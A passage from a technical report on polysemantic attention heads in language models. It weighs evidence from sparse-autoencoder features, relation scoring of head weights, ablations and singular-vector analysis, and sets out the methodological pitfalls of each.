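|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| None of these | 118 | 81.9% |

The study's headline figure of at least 90% polysemantic heads includes every head outside the top row (130 of 144, or 90.3%), even the eight with only one or two stray features. The 81.9% in the bottom row excludes those eight, but also the four heads with two clear roles, which are polysemantic by definition. Counting the four but not the eight gives 122 heads, or 84.7%, which is probably the fairest figure.

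The candidates for a single role include heads that copy prepositions, copy names, continue repeated sequences or attend to the previous token. The domain view predicts heads that cover a subject such as law or food, but none of the candidates that Kissane and colleagues describe does this.

### How far to trust the count

Ten features are a small sample of what a head does. Features for a head's dominant role could fill all ten places even if the head also does other things. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence of a single role, but treat unrelated features as enough to rule one out. They also call the slice lengths an imperfect proxy. An alternative measure, based on how much each head contributes to a feature when the model runs, usually gives a similar ranking but differs noticeably for a few heads.

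The second half of their rule is too strict, because SAE errors can make a single-role head look mixed. In samples of 30 features from each layer, they could interpret about 80% on average. If each of a single-role head's ten features had an independent 80% chance of making sense, only 11% of such heads would have ten clean features, and the rest would miss the top row through noise alone. About 68% would have at least eight, but only 22 of the 144 real heads did. On these assumptions, the model would have about 32 single-role heads, which is more than 14 but still a small minority.

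The correction is larger in the last layer, where only 63% of the sampled features could be interpreted. At that rate, just 22% of single-role heads would have eight or more clean features. The inspection is therefore weaker evidence about these heads, on which the two views disagree most.

The count also depends on what the annotator considers related. For example, all ten features of one head in layer 5 track the context of a passage, but the annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of those contexts had nothing in common.

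### Concepts peak before the last layer

The inspection also recorded what kinds of feature each layer's heads produce. The layers are numbered 0 to 11, so the last third starts at layer 8.

| Layers | Typical features |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single words, word pairs and fragments of names, with a few contexts such as cars |
| 4–6 | Families of verbs, descriptions of how typical or extreme something is, repeated sequences |
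| 7–8 | Reasoning and justification, time and distance, comparisons of size |
| 9 | Specific concepts, such as actions that involve the eyes |
| 10 | Physical and spatial properties, counterfactuals, official titles |
| 11 | Grammatical adjustments, word pairs, single letters |

Features became more abstract up to layer 9 and remained fairly complex in layer 10. Features in the last layer were mostly grammatical. For instance, nine of the ten main features of head 4 in layer 11 copied a single letter. But one head in that layer tracked context over long distances, and simple context features, such as one for news articles, also occurred in late layers.

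This pattern counts against any account in which heads become steadily more thematic until the output. It does not directly contradict Millidge and Black, since they studied a larger model and read directions in the weights rather than SAE features, but it suggests that "late" is too coarse a description. In GPT-2 small, the heads most likely to deal with subjects are in layers 9 and 10, and even those heads mix subjects. The main features of head 2 in layer 9 concern deaths and diagnoses, discrimination against LGBT people, feminism, safety, and problems in general.

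### Copying digits and completing web addresses

A list of features cannot show that the model relies on a head for two jobs, so Kissane and colleagues tested head 2 in layer 10 without using SAEs. Its main features suggested that it copies digits, as in a series of captions that begins "Image 2/8" and continues with "Image 5/8", and that it also supplies the characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/".

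They wrote artificial prompts for each job. In one set, a noun and a digit are followed by filler text and the same noun, and the model should repeat the digit. The other set consists of shortened Twitter links that end in random characters. They then removed each of the twelve heads in layer 10 in turn and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Removing head 2 worsened predictions the most on both sets.

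This is good evidence that one late head contributes to two quite different tasks. A third set of prompts, unrelated to either task, would make it stronger, because a head that mattered on every kind of text would also come first on both lists. Neither task is a subject area, so the result doesn't show that a late head can handle several subjects.

The same check was harder for other heads. When the team searched ordinary web text for the behaviours that the features suggested, the results were messier, partly because the first descriptions were too broad. A description such as "continues a sequence" could turn out to be true only of whole numbers. The claim about the other 129 heads outside the top row therefore rests mainly on reading features.

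### Three behaviours in a four-layer model

The first clear case of a polysemantic attention head came from a much smaller model in 2023, a transformer with four layers of attention and no MLPs. Researchers studying how it completes code documentation noticed that head 4 in layer 1, the second of the four layers, behaved differently in different parts of a prompt. They collected about five million of the head's attention patterns on 5,000 texts from the training data. Most often the head attended to the few tokens just before the current one, but it also continued repeated sequences and attended from one indented line to a more deeply indented one. Many patterns fitted none of the researchers' categories.

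To test whether these behaviours matter, the researchers wrote prompts for each and forced the head to attend only to the start of the text at the critical position. The share of prompts on which the model ranked the right token first fell from 93% to 25% on repeated sequences and from 100% to 4% on indentation. On the previous-token prompts, it fell only from 100% to 80%, but the average probability of the right token dropped from 0.87 to 0.40. Disabling the head at other positions made little difference, so these drops did not come from a general disturbance of the model.

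These prompts were all pieces of code, so the head performs at least three different operations within a single kind of text. It is polysemantic if each operation counts as a role, but these tests show it working in only one domain. Evidence that a head performs several operations therefore doesn't by itself show that it handles several subjects.

### HeadVis and the line-width head

The clearest example so far comes from Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model made by Anthropic. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who work at the company, present an interactive tool for studying heads across a wide range of text instead of on one chosen task. A user picks a head with an extreme value on some measure and browses the passages on which it is most active. The tool can then split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at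 the attended position, and do the same for the head's output.

One head that Luger and colleagues examined, in an early layer, was already known from research on how the model breaks lines of text. At the end of a line, it attends from the newline token to the previous newline and helps compute the line's width. They found that it does two other things on ordinary text. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

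To check whether the head itself treats these cases differently, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They collected the queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens on which the head had its strongest effect. In all three sets, years, words and newlines formed separate clusters. The same analysis of another head, which helps the model choose answers to multiple-choice questions, gave one continuous cloud, so PCA does not always produce clusters. But PCA captures only variation, and two groups of vectors can differ greatly in ways that don't affect where a head attends. Luger and colleagues therefore treat it as a source of hypotheses. A stronger test would be to replace the head with three new ones, each with a single behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has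 yet done this for this head.

The clusters support counting three behaviours rather than two, even though years and long words both involve joining pieces that the tokenizer has separated. A comparison of features also supports this, because the features that the head treats most like a year feature are all about years. A systematic test showed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor the feature attributions had revealed.

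Luger and colleagues chose this head because its behaviours separate clearly, and they expect to find more like it. This example is weak evidence of how common such heads are, and it is not from a late layer. They found attention patterns in the middle layers much harder to interpret from the tokens alone.

### Twenty relations in six models

Feature inspection takes many hours of reading, and its categories depend on the reader. Elhelo and Geva avoid both problems with a fixed list of jobs that they can look for in the weights of any head. Their method, MAPS (short for Mapping Attention head ParameterS), uses the token-by-token table $M$ computed from a head's weights. For a relation $R$, such as country to capital, they collect a list $D_R$ of word pairs $(s,t)$ and compute

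$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\,\big],$$

where $m_s$ is the row of the table for the source word. The score is the fraction of pairs whose target is among the $k$ highest entries in that row. Pythia's list has 32 countries, so a head needs five correct capitals to pass the threshold of 15%.

| Category | Relations |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Copying a word, copying a name, word to first letter, word to last letter, year to following year |
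| Knowledge | Country to capital, country to language, object to class, product to company, occupation to workplace |
| Linguistic | Adjective to comparative, adjective to superlative, noun to pronoun, verb to past tense, and word to antonym, synonym, homophone or compound |
| Translation | English to French, English to Spanish |

Elhelo and Geva computed these scores for GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The relations vary slightly between models because both words in a pair must be single tokens. To check the threshold, they filled matrices with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the real weights. In five of the models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of its 1,200 real heads.

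About four in five heads of GPT-2 xl implement none of the relations on the list, and MAPS cannot show whether those heads have one job, several or none.

To test whether the model uses the heads it found, Elhelo and Geva removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and asked the model questions that require it, such as "The capital of France is". They set the heads' outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt only. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads, and they also tried the model on control tasks that need other relations. The results for Pythia 12B, as fractions of correct answers, were:

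| Relation | Heads removed | Intact model | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Verb to past tense | 150 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.03, 0.02 |
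| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying a name | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Object to class | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| Noun to pronoun | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Copying a word | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

Removing the heads for capitals destroyed the model's ability to name capitals but left its performance on the control tasks intact. Removing the heads for comparatives impaired the control tasks as well as comparatives. The effects were often smaller in the Llama models. Removing 133 heads from Llama-3.1 70B reduced its accuracy at naming official languages only from 96% to 90%, and its performance on pronouns did not change. Accuracy at copying names, however, fell from 99% to 5%.

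The experiment confirms that the scores identify heads that matter for a relation. It does not test polysemanticity, because Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks whose heads overlapped as little as possible with the heads they removed. A direct test would be to remove a single head that MAPS assigns to two unrelated relations and measure performance on both tasks, as in the experiment on digits and web addresses.

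The study's best evidence for mixtures comes instead from heads whose function seemed already known. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified three name movers, which complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" by attending to "Mary" and copying it. MAPS recovered all three, along with two heads that suppress names, but each of the five also implements a range of other relations. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads known for copying names or colours also map years to the following year and countries to their languages and capitals. Names, dates and geography have no obvious subject in common.

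The job such a head performs can depend on the prompt. The weights of head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small copy 88% of the listed names. The head's output promoted the name in only 23% of cases on prompts of the form "This is a document about" a person, but in 92% of cases when the prompt was a list in which each name appeared twice. A researcher who used only the first kind of prompt could easily have missed that this head copies names.

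### Whether larger models share heads more

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, as larger models pack more functions into each head. They cite no measurement for this. The MAPS results point the other way. Among the heads that implement at least one relation, Elhelo and Geva counted those with relations from two or more categories:

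| Model | Heads with relations from several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

A fall of this kind is plausible, since a model with 5,120 heads has less need to use one head for several jobs than a model with 1,200. But the whole decline comes from differences between model families. Within a family, size made no difference. The two Pythia models have the same share, and so do the two Llama models, although one Llama model is almost nine times as large. The families also differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture.

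Elhelo and Geva regard Llama-3.1 8B as an exception to the trend and suggest that its low share may come from grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value weights. But Llama-3.1 70B also uses grouped-query attention, so this explanation would apply to it as well. Without the Llama models, the evidence for a trend consists of three families and a fall from 38% to 20%.

The measure may also be less sensitive in the Llama models. In GPT-2 xl, 60 heads map countries to capitals, but in Llama-3.1 70B 26 do, although it has more than four times as many heads. If fewer heads pass the threshold for any one relation, fewer will pass it for two, even if the heads are no more specialised. The categories also group relations by type of operation rather than by subject. A head that links countries to capitals and products to companies counts as having one category, "knowledge".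 A head that maps countries to languages and English words to Spanish ones counts as having two.

There is therefore no good evidence that polysemanticity grows with scale, and only weak evidence that it doesn't. Like Campregher and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia, a test of this claim would need many model sizes from one family to be convincing. It would also need to cover a wider set of jobs.

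### Several directions inside one name mover

*Beyond Components* also re-examines the name movers of GPT-2 small, but divides each head into its singular directions instead of testing it for relations between words. The method assigns every direction in every head and MLP a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that direction remains. With the model's own weights fixed, training adjusts these numbers to minimise

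$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p \,\Vert\, p_{m}\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

The first term measures how far the reduced model's predictions, $p_m$, differ from the original predictions, $p$. The second penalizes every direction that remains. Directions the task does not need should therefore end up near zero.

About 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where the full model reached 79%. About 3% were enough for 75% accuracy on sentences that end in "he" or "she", where the full model reached 77%. The reduction worked less well on a task about years, where the reduced model's exact-match score was only 33%.

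Head 6 in layer 9, a name mover, kept several directions in its QK circuit. The first responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to any other. The seventh separates people from actions, averaging +3.5 for names such as "Mary" and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th responds to names wherever they occur, often more strongly to the first mention than to later ones (in one example, 5.2 for the first "Kevin" and 2.1 for a later one).

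*Beyond Components* presents these directions as independent computations in one head. They are algebraically separate but hardly unrelated, and all three could be parts of one role. A head that copies names has to distinguish names from verbs and give weight to the names, and it needs somewhere to attend, such as the first token, when there is nothing to copy. The SVD would have split the head even if it had only one role, and training on one task at a time could not have revealed jobs outside that task. The other relations found by MAPS are better evidence that name movers do unrelated things.

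The study does show that single directions can have a predictable effect on the output. It identified directions in several heads that promote masculine or feminine pronouns, and set each one to the activation typical of the opposite gender. This changed 84% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 5% of its "she" predictions to "he". Reversing every prediction of either pronoun required a change five times as large.

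One direction in the same experiment had a misleading word list. The strongest direction of head 7 in layer 11 promotes "herself", "her" and "she", and its singular value is more than twice that of most of the pronoun directions that training kept. Yet it was almost equally active on sentences about men and about women (0.76 and 0.77), and training reduced its weight nearly to zero. An analyst who looked only at the word list would have concluded that the head recognises women, which it does not do on this task.

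## The view that the domain comes from the method of analysis

On this view, the themes that analysts find in late heads come at least partly from the analysts' tools. A head contains only numbers, and each step from those numbers to a label such as "law" could add a pattern that the head lacks. These objections also apply to the evidence for mixed heads, because analysts identify a head's unrelated functions from the same kinds of list.

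### Related words have similar output vectors

Words with similar uses have similar output vectors, so their scores in a vocabulary projection rise together. A direction that happens to point towards "frost" will also give high scores to "snow" and "ice", and an analyst will see a winter theme, even if the model uses the direction for something else.

Millidge and Black's random matrices produced no themes, but this is a weak control. In the 1,024 dimensions of GPT-2 medium, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every token's output vector. If the output vectors are spread evenly, its cosine similarity with a given token is typically about 0.03, and the best of 50,000 tokens reaches only about 0.13. A close relative of that token, with a similarity of 0.6 to it, would then reach about 0.08 on average. A few hundred unrelated tokens score as high by chance, so the top-ranked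 tokens are mostly unrelated to each other, however many clusters the vocabulary contains.

Trained heads probably write more into the part of the space that the rest of the model uses, and a random direction from that part could pass much closer to a cluster of words than one from the whole space. A matched control would therefore draw its random directions from that part. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a control for SAEs. They measured how real activations vary together over 100,000 tokens and drew random vectors with the same covariance. One could do the same with the write directions of all late heads, then give readers real and random lists without saying which were which. If readers found themes equally often in both, the themes would reflect the vocabulary rather than the heads.

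Clusters cannot explain all the evidence, however. They predict that a head which promotes "Paris" will also promote "Rome" and "Madrid", but not that it will match each country with its own capital, as the heads in Elhelo and Geva's study do. Millidge and Black's deletion of the "fire" direction is also informative. Deleting rule $k$ changes the score of a word with output vector $w$ by

$$-\,\sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot w),$$

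where $x$ is the head's attention-weighted input. Vocabulary projection measures only the last factor, which clusters could account for. The factor $x\cdot u_k$ depends on what the head reads. Since the deletion lowered "fire" on a prompt that called for it, the head must have been reading something relevant there, though this is only one example.

### Topics from a table of word counts

Latent semantic analysis, a technique from information retrieval that is much older than transformers, finds topics without any neural network. It starts with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each document, and applies the SVD to the counts. Take two court reports and two recipes:

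| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| court | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| oven | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strongest direction, with a singular value of 3, combines "judge" and "court" equally. The next, with a value of 2, combines "bread" and "oven". The third, with a value of 1, gives "judge" and "court" opposite signs and so separates the two reports. In practice, analysts leave out the most common words and reduce the weight of other frequent ones, because otherwise the strongest direction mostly reflects how common each word is, much like the first direction of many heads in GPT-2 medium.

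Readable directions do not prove sophisticated processing, because words on one subject occur in the same documents and the SVD detects this pattern. But learning which words occur together helps a model predict text, which is what it is trained to do. A head that had learned only this for legal words would still be a law head, though it would be wrong to say it had a concept of law.

Word counts can account for a direction about newspapers and another about recordings, but they don't explain why six consecutive directions about writing and media belong to the same head. The loose clusters that Millidge and Black noticed in early layers, such as words typical of sports articles, look more like the output of latent semantic analysis. One could test this by factorising a word-by-document table from the model's training data and measuring how closely the resulting topics match the lists from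 each layer.

### Directions that can rotate into one another

The SVD separates a matrix's rules by their strength. When two rules are equally strong, the separation is arbitrary. Suppose the first coordinate stands for law and the second for food, and a head doubles both:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}
=2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=2\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

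The first version has one rule for law and one for food. The second has one rule for law and food together, and another that contrasts law with food. Both are valid decompositions of the same matrix, but an analyst who projected the second would find "judge" and "bread" in the same list.

Strengths that are nearly equal cause a milder form of the problem. If law has a strength of 2.1 and food 1.9, a small disturbance of 0.1 added to each of the two zero entries turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees, so the "law" direction contains a good deal of food. With strengths of 4 and 2, the same disturbance turns them by less than 3 degrees. The weights of a trained model are fixed, so the disturbance is whatever training left in the matrix besides the useful rules.

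A graph that Millidge and Black first published seemed to show that nearly all the singular values of an OV matrix were about equal. Millidge replied that the graph was misleading because it continued past the 64th value, where the values drop almost to zero. On a logarithmic scale, this drop made all the earlier values look alike. Plotted alone, the first 64 values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and Millidge judged that none was close enough to its neighbours to cause this instability.

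That answer is reasonable for the strongest directions but less so for the rest. If the values fell by a constant percentage from, say, 10 to 0.6, each would be about 4% smaller than the one before. The gap between neighbours would be about 0.4 at the top and 0.03 at the bottom, so a disturbance that hardly affected the first few directions could thoroughly mix the last ones. This may be one reason a head's lists tend to lose coherence after about thirty directions.

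Rotation does much less damage to claims about whole heads. Turn two write directions by an angle $\theta$:

$$v_1'=\cos\theta\,v_1+\sin\theta\,v_2,\qquad v_2'=-\sin\theta\,v_1+\cos\theta\,v_2 .$$

Both new vectors lie in the plane of the old ones, so the head can write to exactly the same places as before. For any word with output vector $w$, the cross terms cancel and

$$(w\cdot v_1')^2+(w\cdot v_2')^2=(w\cdot v_1)^2+(w\cdot v_2)^2 .$$

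If "court" scores 3 and 1 on the original directions, rotating them by 45 degrees changes the scores to about 2.8 and −1.4, but the squares still add up to 10. If a head had one direction for lawsuits and another for prisons, mixing the two would still leave it writing to legal words, and a reader would probably still call it a law head. The objection matters more for the narrower claim that each direction represents one aspect of the subject.

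If a head has unrelated topics, rotation would mix them in the same list, so a jumbled list could come from rotation alone. Clean lists on unrelated topics, such as those for frost and for animals in head 3 of layer 22, are harder to dismiss as artefacts, because mixing would have put words from both topics in each list.

### The same unit on different texts

Making word lists from a unit's weights requires no input text, but any study of when a unit is active depends on the texts it uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this dependence can mislead. They ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT and took a 768-number vector for each one from the final layer. They then read the ten sentences with the highest values for a single coordinate of this vector (a neuron).

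The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described historical events, and the sentences from novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each set alone would have supported a confident label. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections of text in the study.

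Random directions looked just as meaningful as these neurons, so the results do not establish that the neurons are polysemantic. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random draws. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the arrangement of the sentence vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences are close together within it, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Random directions gave themes here but not in Millidge and Black's control, probably because the sentence vectors are much more tightly clustered than the output vectors of words.

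The study also found directions with a stable meaning. It divided the sentences of each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would do so in a single collection, and almost none in all four. But the words with the most stable directions were mostly ones like "can", "is" and "was", which aren't specific to any domain.

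Testing an attention head's proposed domain on several kinds of text helps guard against the illusion. Ferrando and Voita compared code, arithmetic and several languages, so the illusion is fairly unlikely to explain their code heads. A head that seemed to track law in a collection of court reports could still be an example of it, because the passages that activate the head most strongly in novels might concern something else.

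### Labellers who find too many patterns

The random draws in the BERT study also show how readily people see themes. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and only one did in another 11. On average, an annotator reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Some of those patterns were presumably real, since a collection of questions or novels has recurring subjects. The annotators also differed widely, with one recording 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

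The patterns in random sets covered about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with almost seven for neurons and for random directions. Millidge and Black's strict threshold of 70 to 80% of the words in a list should therefore exclude most patterns that arise by chance, but not those that come from clustering.

Language models have their own biases as labellers. Millidge and Black found that GPT-3 tended to assign meanings to lists that had none, and that its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. It gave every list a theme if too many of the examples were readable, and gave none if too many were unreadable. If one example concerned fire, it sometimes labelled other lists as being about fire too. Millidge and Black added a second prompt to check each proposed meaning, but thought this only partly corrected the bias.

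Millidge and Black's results suggest that some bias towards finding themes remained in GPT-3's labels. When they labelled MLP directions by hand, the weaker directions were less readable. When GPT-3 did the labelling, the share labelled readable stayed at about 70 to 80% across the first 30 directions. They call this a major inconsistency. It would be expected if GPT-3 supplied themes for weak directions where people saw none, although the two sets of labels covered different models and numbers of directions. Elhelo and Geva's check of GPT-4o suggested a similar bias.

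A better check is to use the label for prediction. One labeller writes a description of the unit, and another uses the description to guess which new passages will activate it. An invented theme should fail this test because it wouldn't help the second labeller guess.

### Readable features from untrained networks

This kind of prediction test is standard for SAEs, but passing it does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained new SAEs. In one version they kept the trained embeddings and output matrix, and in another they randomised those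 too.

For each SAE, Llama-3.1 70B described 100 features and then used the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated them. In the largest models, features from the randomised networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word got a new random vector each time it appeared. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from language itself, since each word is rare and has its own vector, and a random network largely preserves this pattern.

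They also found that features in trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while features in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. A feature for the word "judge" could therefore arise without training, but one that responds to "judge", "appeal" and "sentencing" alike is harder to explain that way. Variety is only a rough sign of abstraction, though, because the control's features were active on many tokens and had no meaning.

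Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In the main experiments, on layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, they fixed either the dictionary or the activation pattern of each feature at random values and trained only the rest. In a third version, they trained the dictionary vectors but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored almost as well as a normal SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 in their summary) and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

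That version is less random than it sounds, because a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training moves it towards. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a very strong match. The stricter versions did worse on several tests. With a fully fixed dictionary, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

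Their classification result is harder to answer. They tested how well the single best feature could identify properties such as the topic of a news story, a programming language or a profession, which are close to what this report calls domains. At one setting, an SAE with a fixed random dictionary was as accurate as a normal one (0.70). With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a domain by luck, so one feature that is active on legal text is poor evidence that the model has a unit for law. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of SAEs.

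Comparisons with random dictionaries have since given mixed results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect traces of fine-tuning in a model, but random directions worked just as well, so the detection was real but provided no evidence about the trained features. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, trained features matched 58 attributes annotated by medical experts, while a random dictionary matched 19 and individual neurons matched 5. This is encouraging for specialised subjects such as medicine, but it concerns features of a model's representations, not single heads.

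Another check is to retrain an SAE from a different random start and see which features reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between runs of an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Their descriptions more often mentioned phrases and broad groups of meanings, while 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words.

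Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although the unstable features differ between runs, they span much the same subspace. This resembles rotation inside a head, which changes the directions used to describe the head's possible outputs but not the space they span. A theme that disappears when the SAE is retrained may therefore still belong to a real region of the model's activations.

These problems also weaken Kissane and colleagues' count of polysemantic heads, which relies on SAE features. Their test of digits and web addresses did not use SAEs, so the problems don't affect it.

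### When singular vectors match features

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers the best defence of singular vectors. It examines when training would make a head's singular vectors point along the features that the head uses, starting with a toy model in which both are visible. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths. The model must learn to recover the features from that sum, while one head learns to attend whenever the query and key tokens each contain a particular feature.

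With 20 features in ten dimensions and one such pair, the trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose query and key read directions pointed along the pair's two features. Those features also became perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs of different importance, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors, in order of importance.

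The accompanying theorem covers one pair, a query feature $x_1$ and a key feature $y_1$. After ideal training, the QK matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to

$$x_1\,\Sigma_X^{-1}\quad\text{and}\quad y_1\,\Sigma_Y^{-1},\qquad \Sigma_X=\sum_i x_i^{\top}x_i,\quad \Sigma_Y=\sum_i y_i^{\top}y_i .$$

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ only rescale the vectors, and the alignment is exact. Overlap between features makes it inexact. Suppose the head detects law, at (1, 0), and the only other feature is food regulation, at (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to food regulation and about 37 degrees from law. The head has learned to distinguish law from food regulation, and its singular vector reflects that distinction rather than law itself.

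The proof assumes a good deal of its conclusion. It defines the ideal attention pattern by a matrix of exactly this form, as a smooth substitute for "attend when both features are present", and shows that training has no other solution. A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment when the features are spread almost evenly, with a measure of unevenness below 0.5. Franco and colleagues estimate that this measure lies between 10 and 55 in GPT-2, so the guarantee does not apply there. (The estimate itself uses SAE features as a substitute for the true ones.)

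They therefore tested alignment in the toy model at similar levels of unevenness, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is less impressive than it looks, because even a random direction in ten dimensions would reach about 0.6 with the best match among ten singular vectors.

The tests on real models are more persuasive. Nobody can observe the true features of GPT-2 or Pythia directly, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. The score that a query $r$ gives to a key $s$ is a sum over singular directions,

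$$r\,W_{QK}\,s^{\top}=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(r\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot s).$$

If the directions match features and a pair of tokens contains only a few relevant features, a few terms should make up most of the score. To capture what makes a head prefer one token, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from that token's score, then split the difference into terms.

Earlier research had linked some heads in Pythia-160M (12 layers) to sentences like the one about John and Mary. The scores for these heads became concentrated in fewer directions as training progressed. By the end, one to four directions were typically enough to account for a head's preference, though some heads showed much weaker concentration. A small number of directions was also enough for most of the GPT-2 heads examined on the same task.

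The team then rotated the singular vectors at random, and the concentration disappeared. The rotated matrix has the same rank and singular values as the real one, so it is a much better matched control than a random Gaussian matrix. The result also answers part of the rotation objection, because if the directions in these heads were arbitrary, another set should have shown the concentration too.

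The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Analysts who read only a head's strongest directions could therefore miss the ones that contribute most on a given text. In the toy model, the weakest directions were also the most likely to be mixed. When a head had more pairs to recognise than dimensions, the most important pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the least important shared the last one.

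This defence covers only the QK circuit. The word lists behind most domain heads come from the OV circuit, which neither the theorems nor the tests on GPT-2 and Pythia address. Millidge and Black had much less success projecting QK directions onto the vocabulary, so the best-supported directions are also the hardest to interpret as domains. The sentences about names do not test for domains either. A comparable test for domains would check whether a head's output on legal text is concentrated in a few write directions, and whether rotating those directions removes the effect.

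## Whether a collection of topics counts as one role

Head 10 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has ten main features, each of which responds to one kind of context and promotes words that suit it. Kissane and colleagues labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated. They called this a conservative choice and said that, under a broader grouping, the head could be a general "context" head with a single role. Both labels fit the same ten features, so the choice between them depends on how different two topics must be to count as separate roles.

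The first two views of late heads disagree on whether a collection of topics counts as one role. Millidge and Black accepted "organisations and groups" as one subject that covers both musicians and teams. If a subject can be that broad, it is not obvious why "context" is too broad.

### Different features, one way of matching

Luger and colleagues faced a similar problem with a middle-layer head of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier research had linked to multiple-choice questions. They looked at a wide range of text, and none of the passages where the head was most active was a multiple-choice question. They then examined which pairs of features made the head attend where it did.

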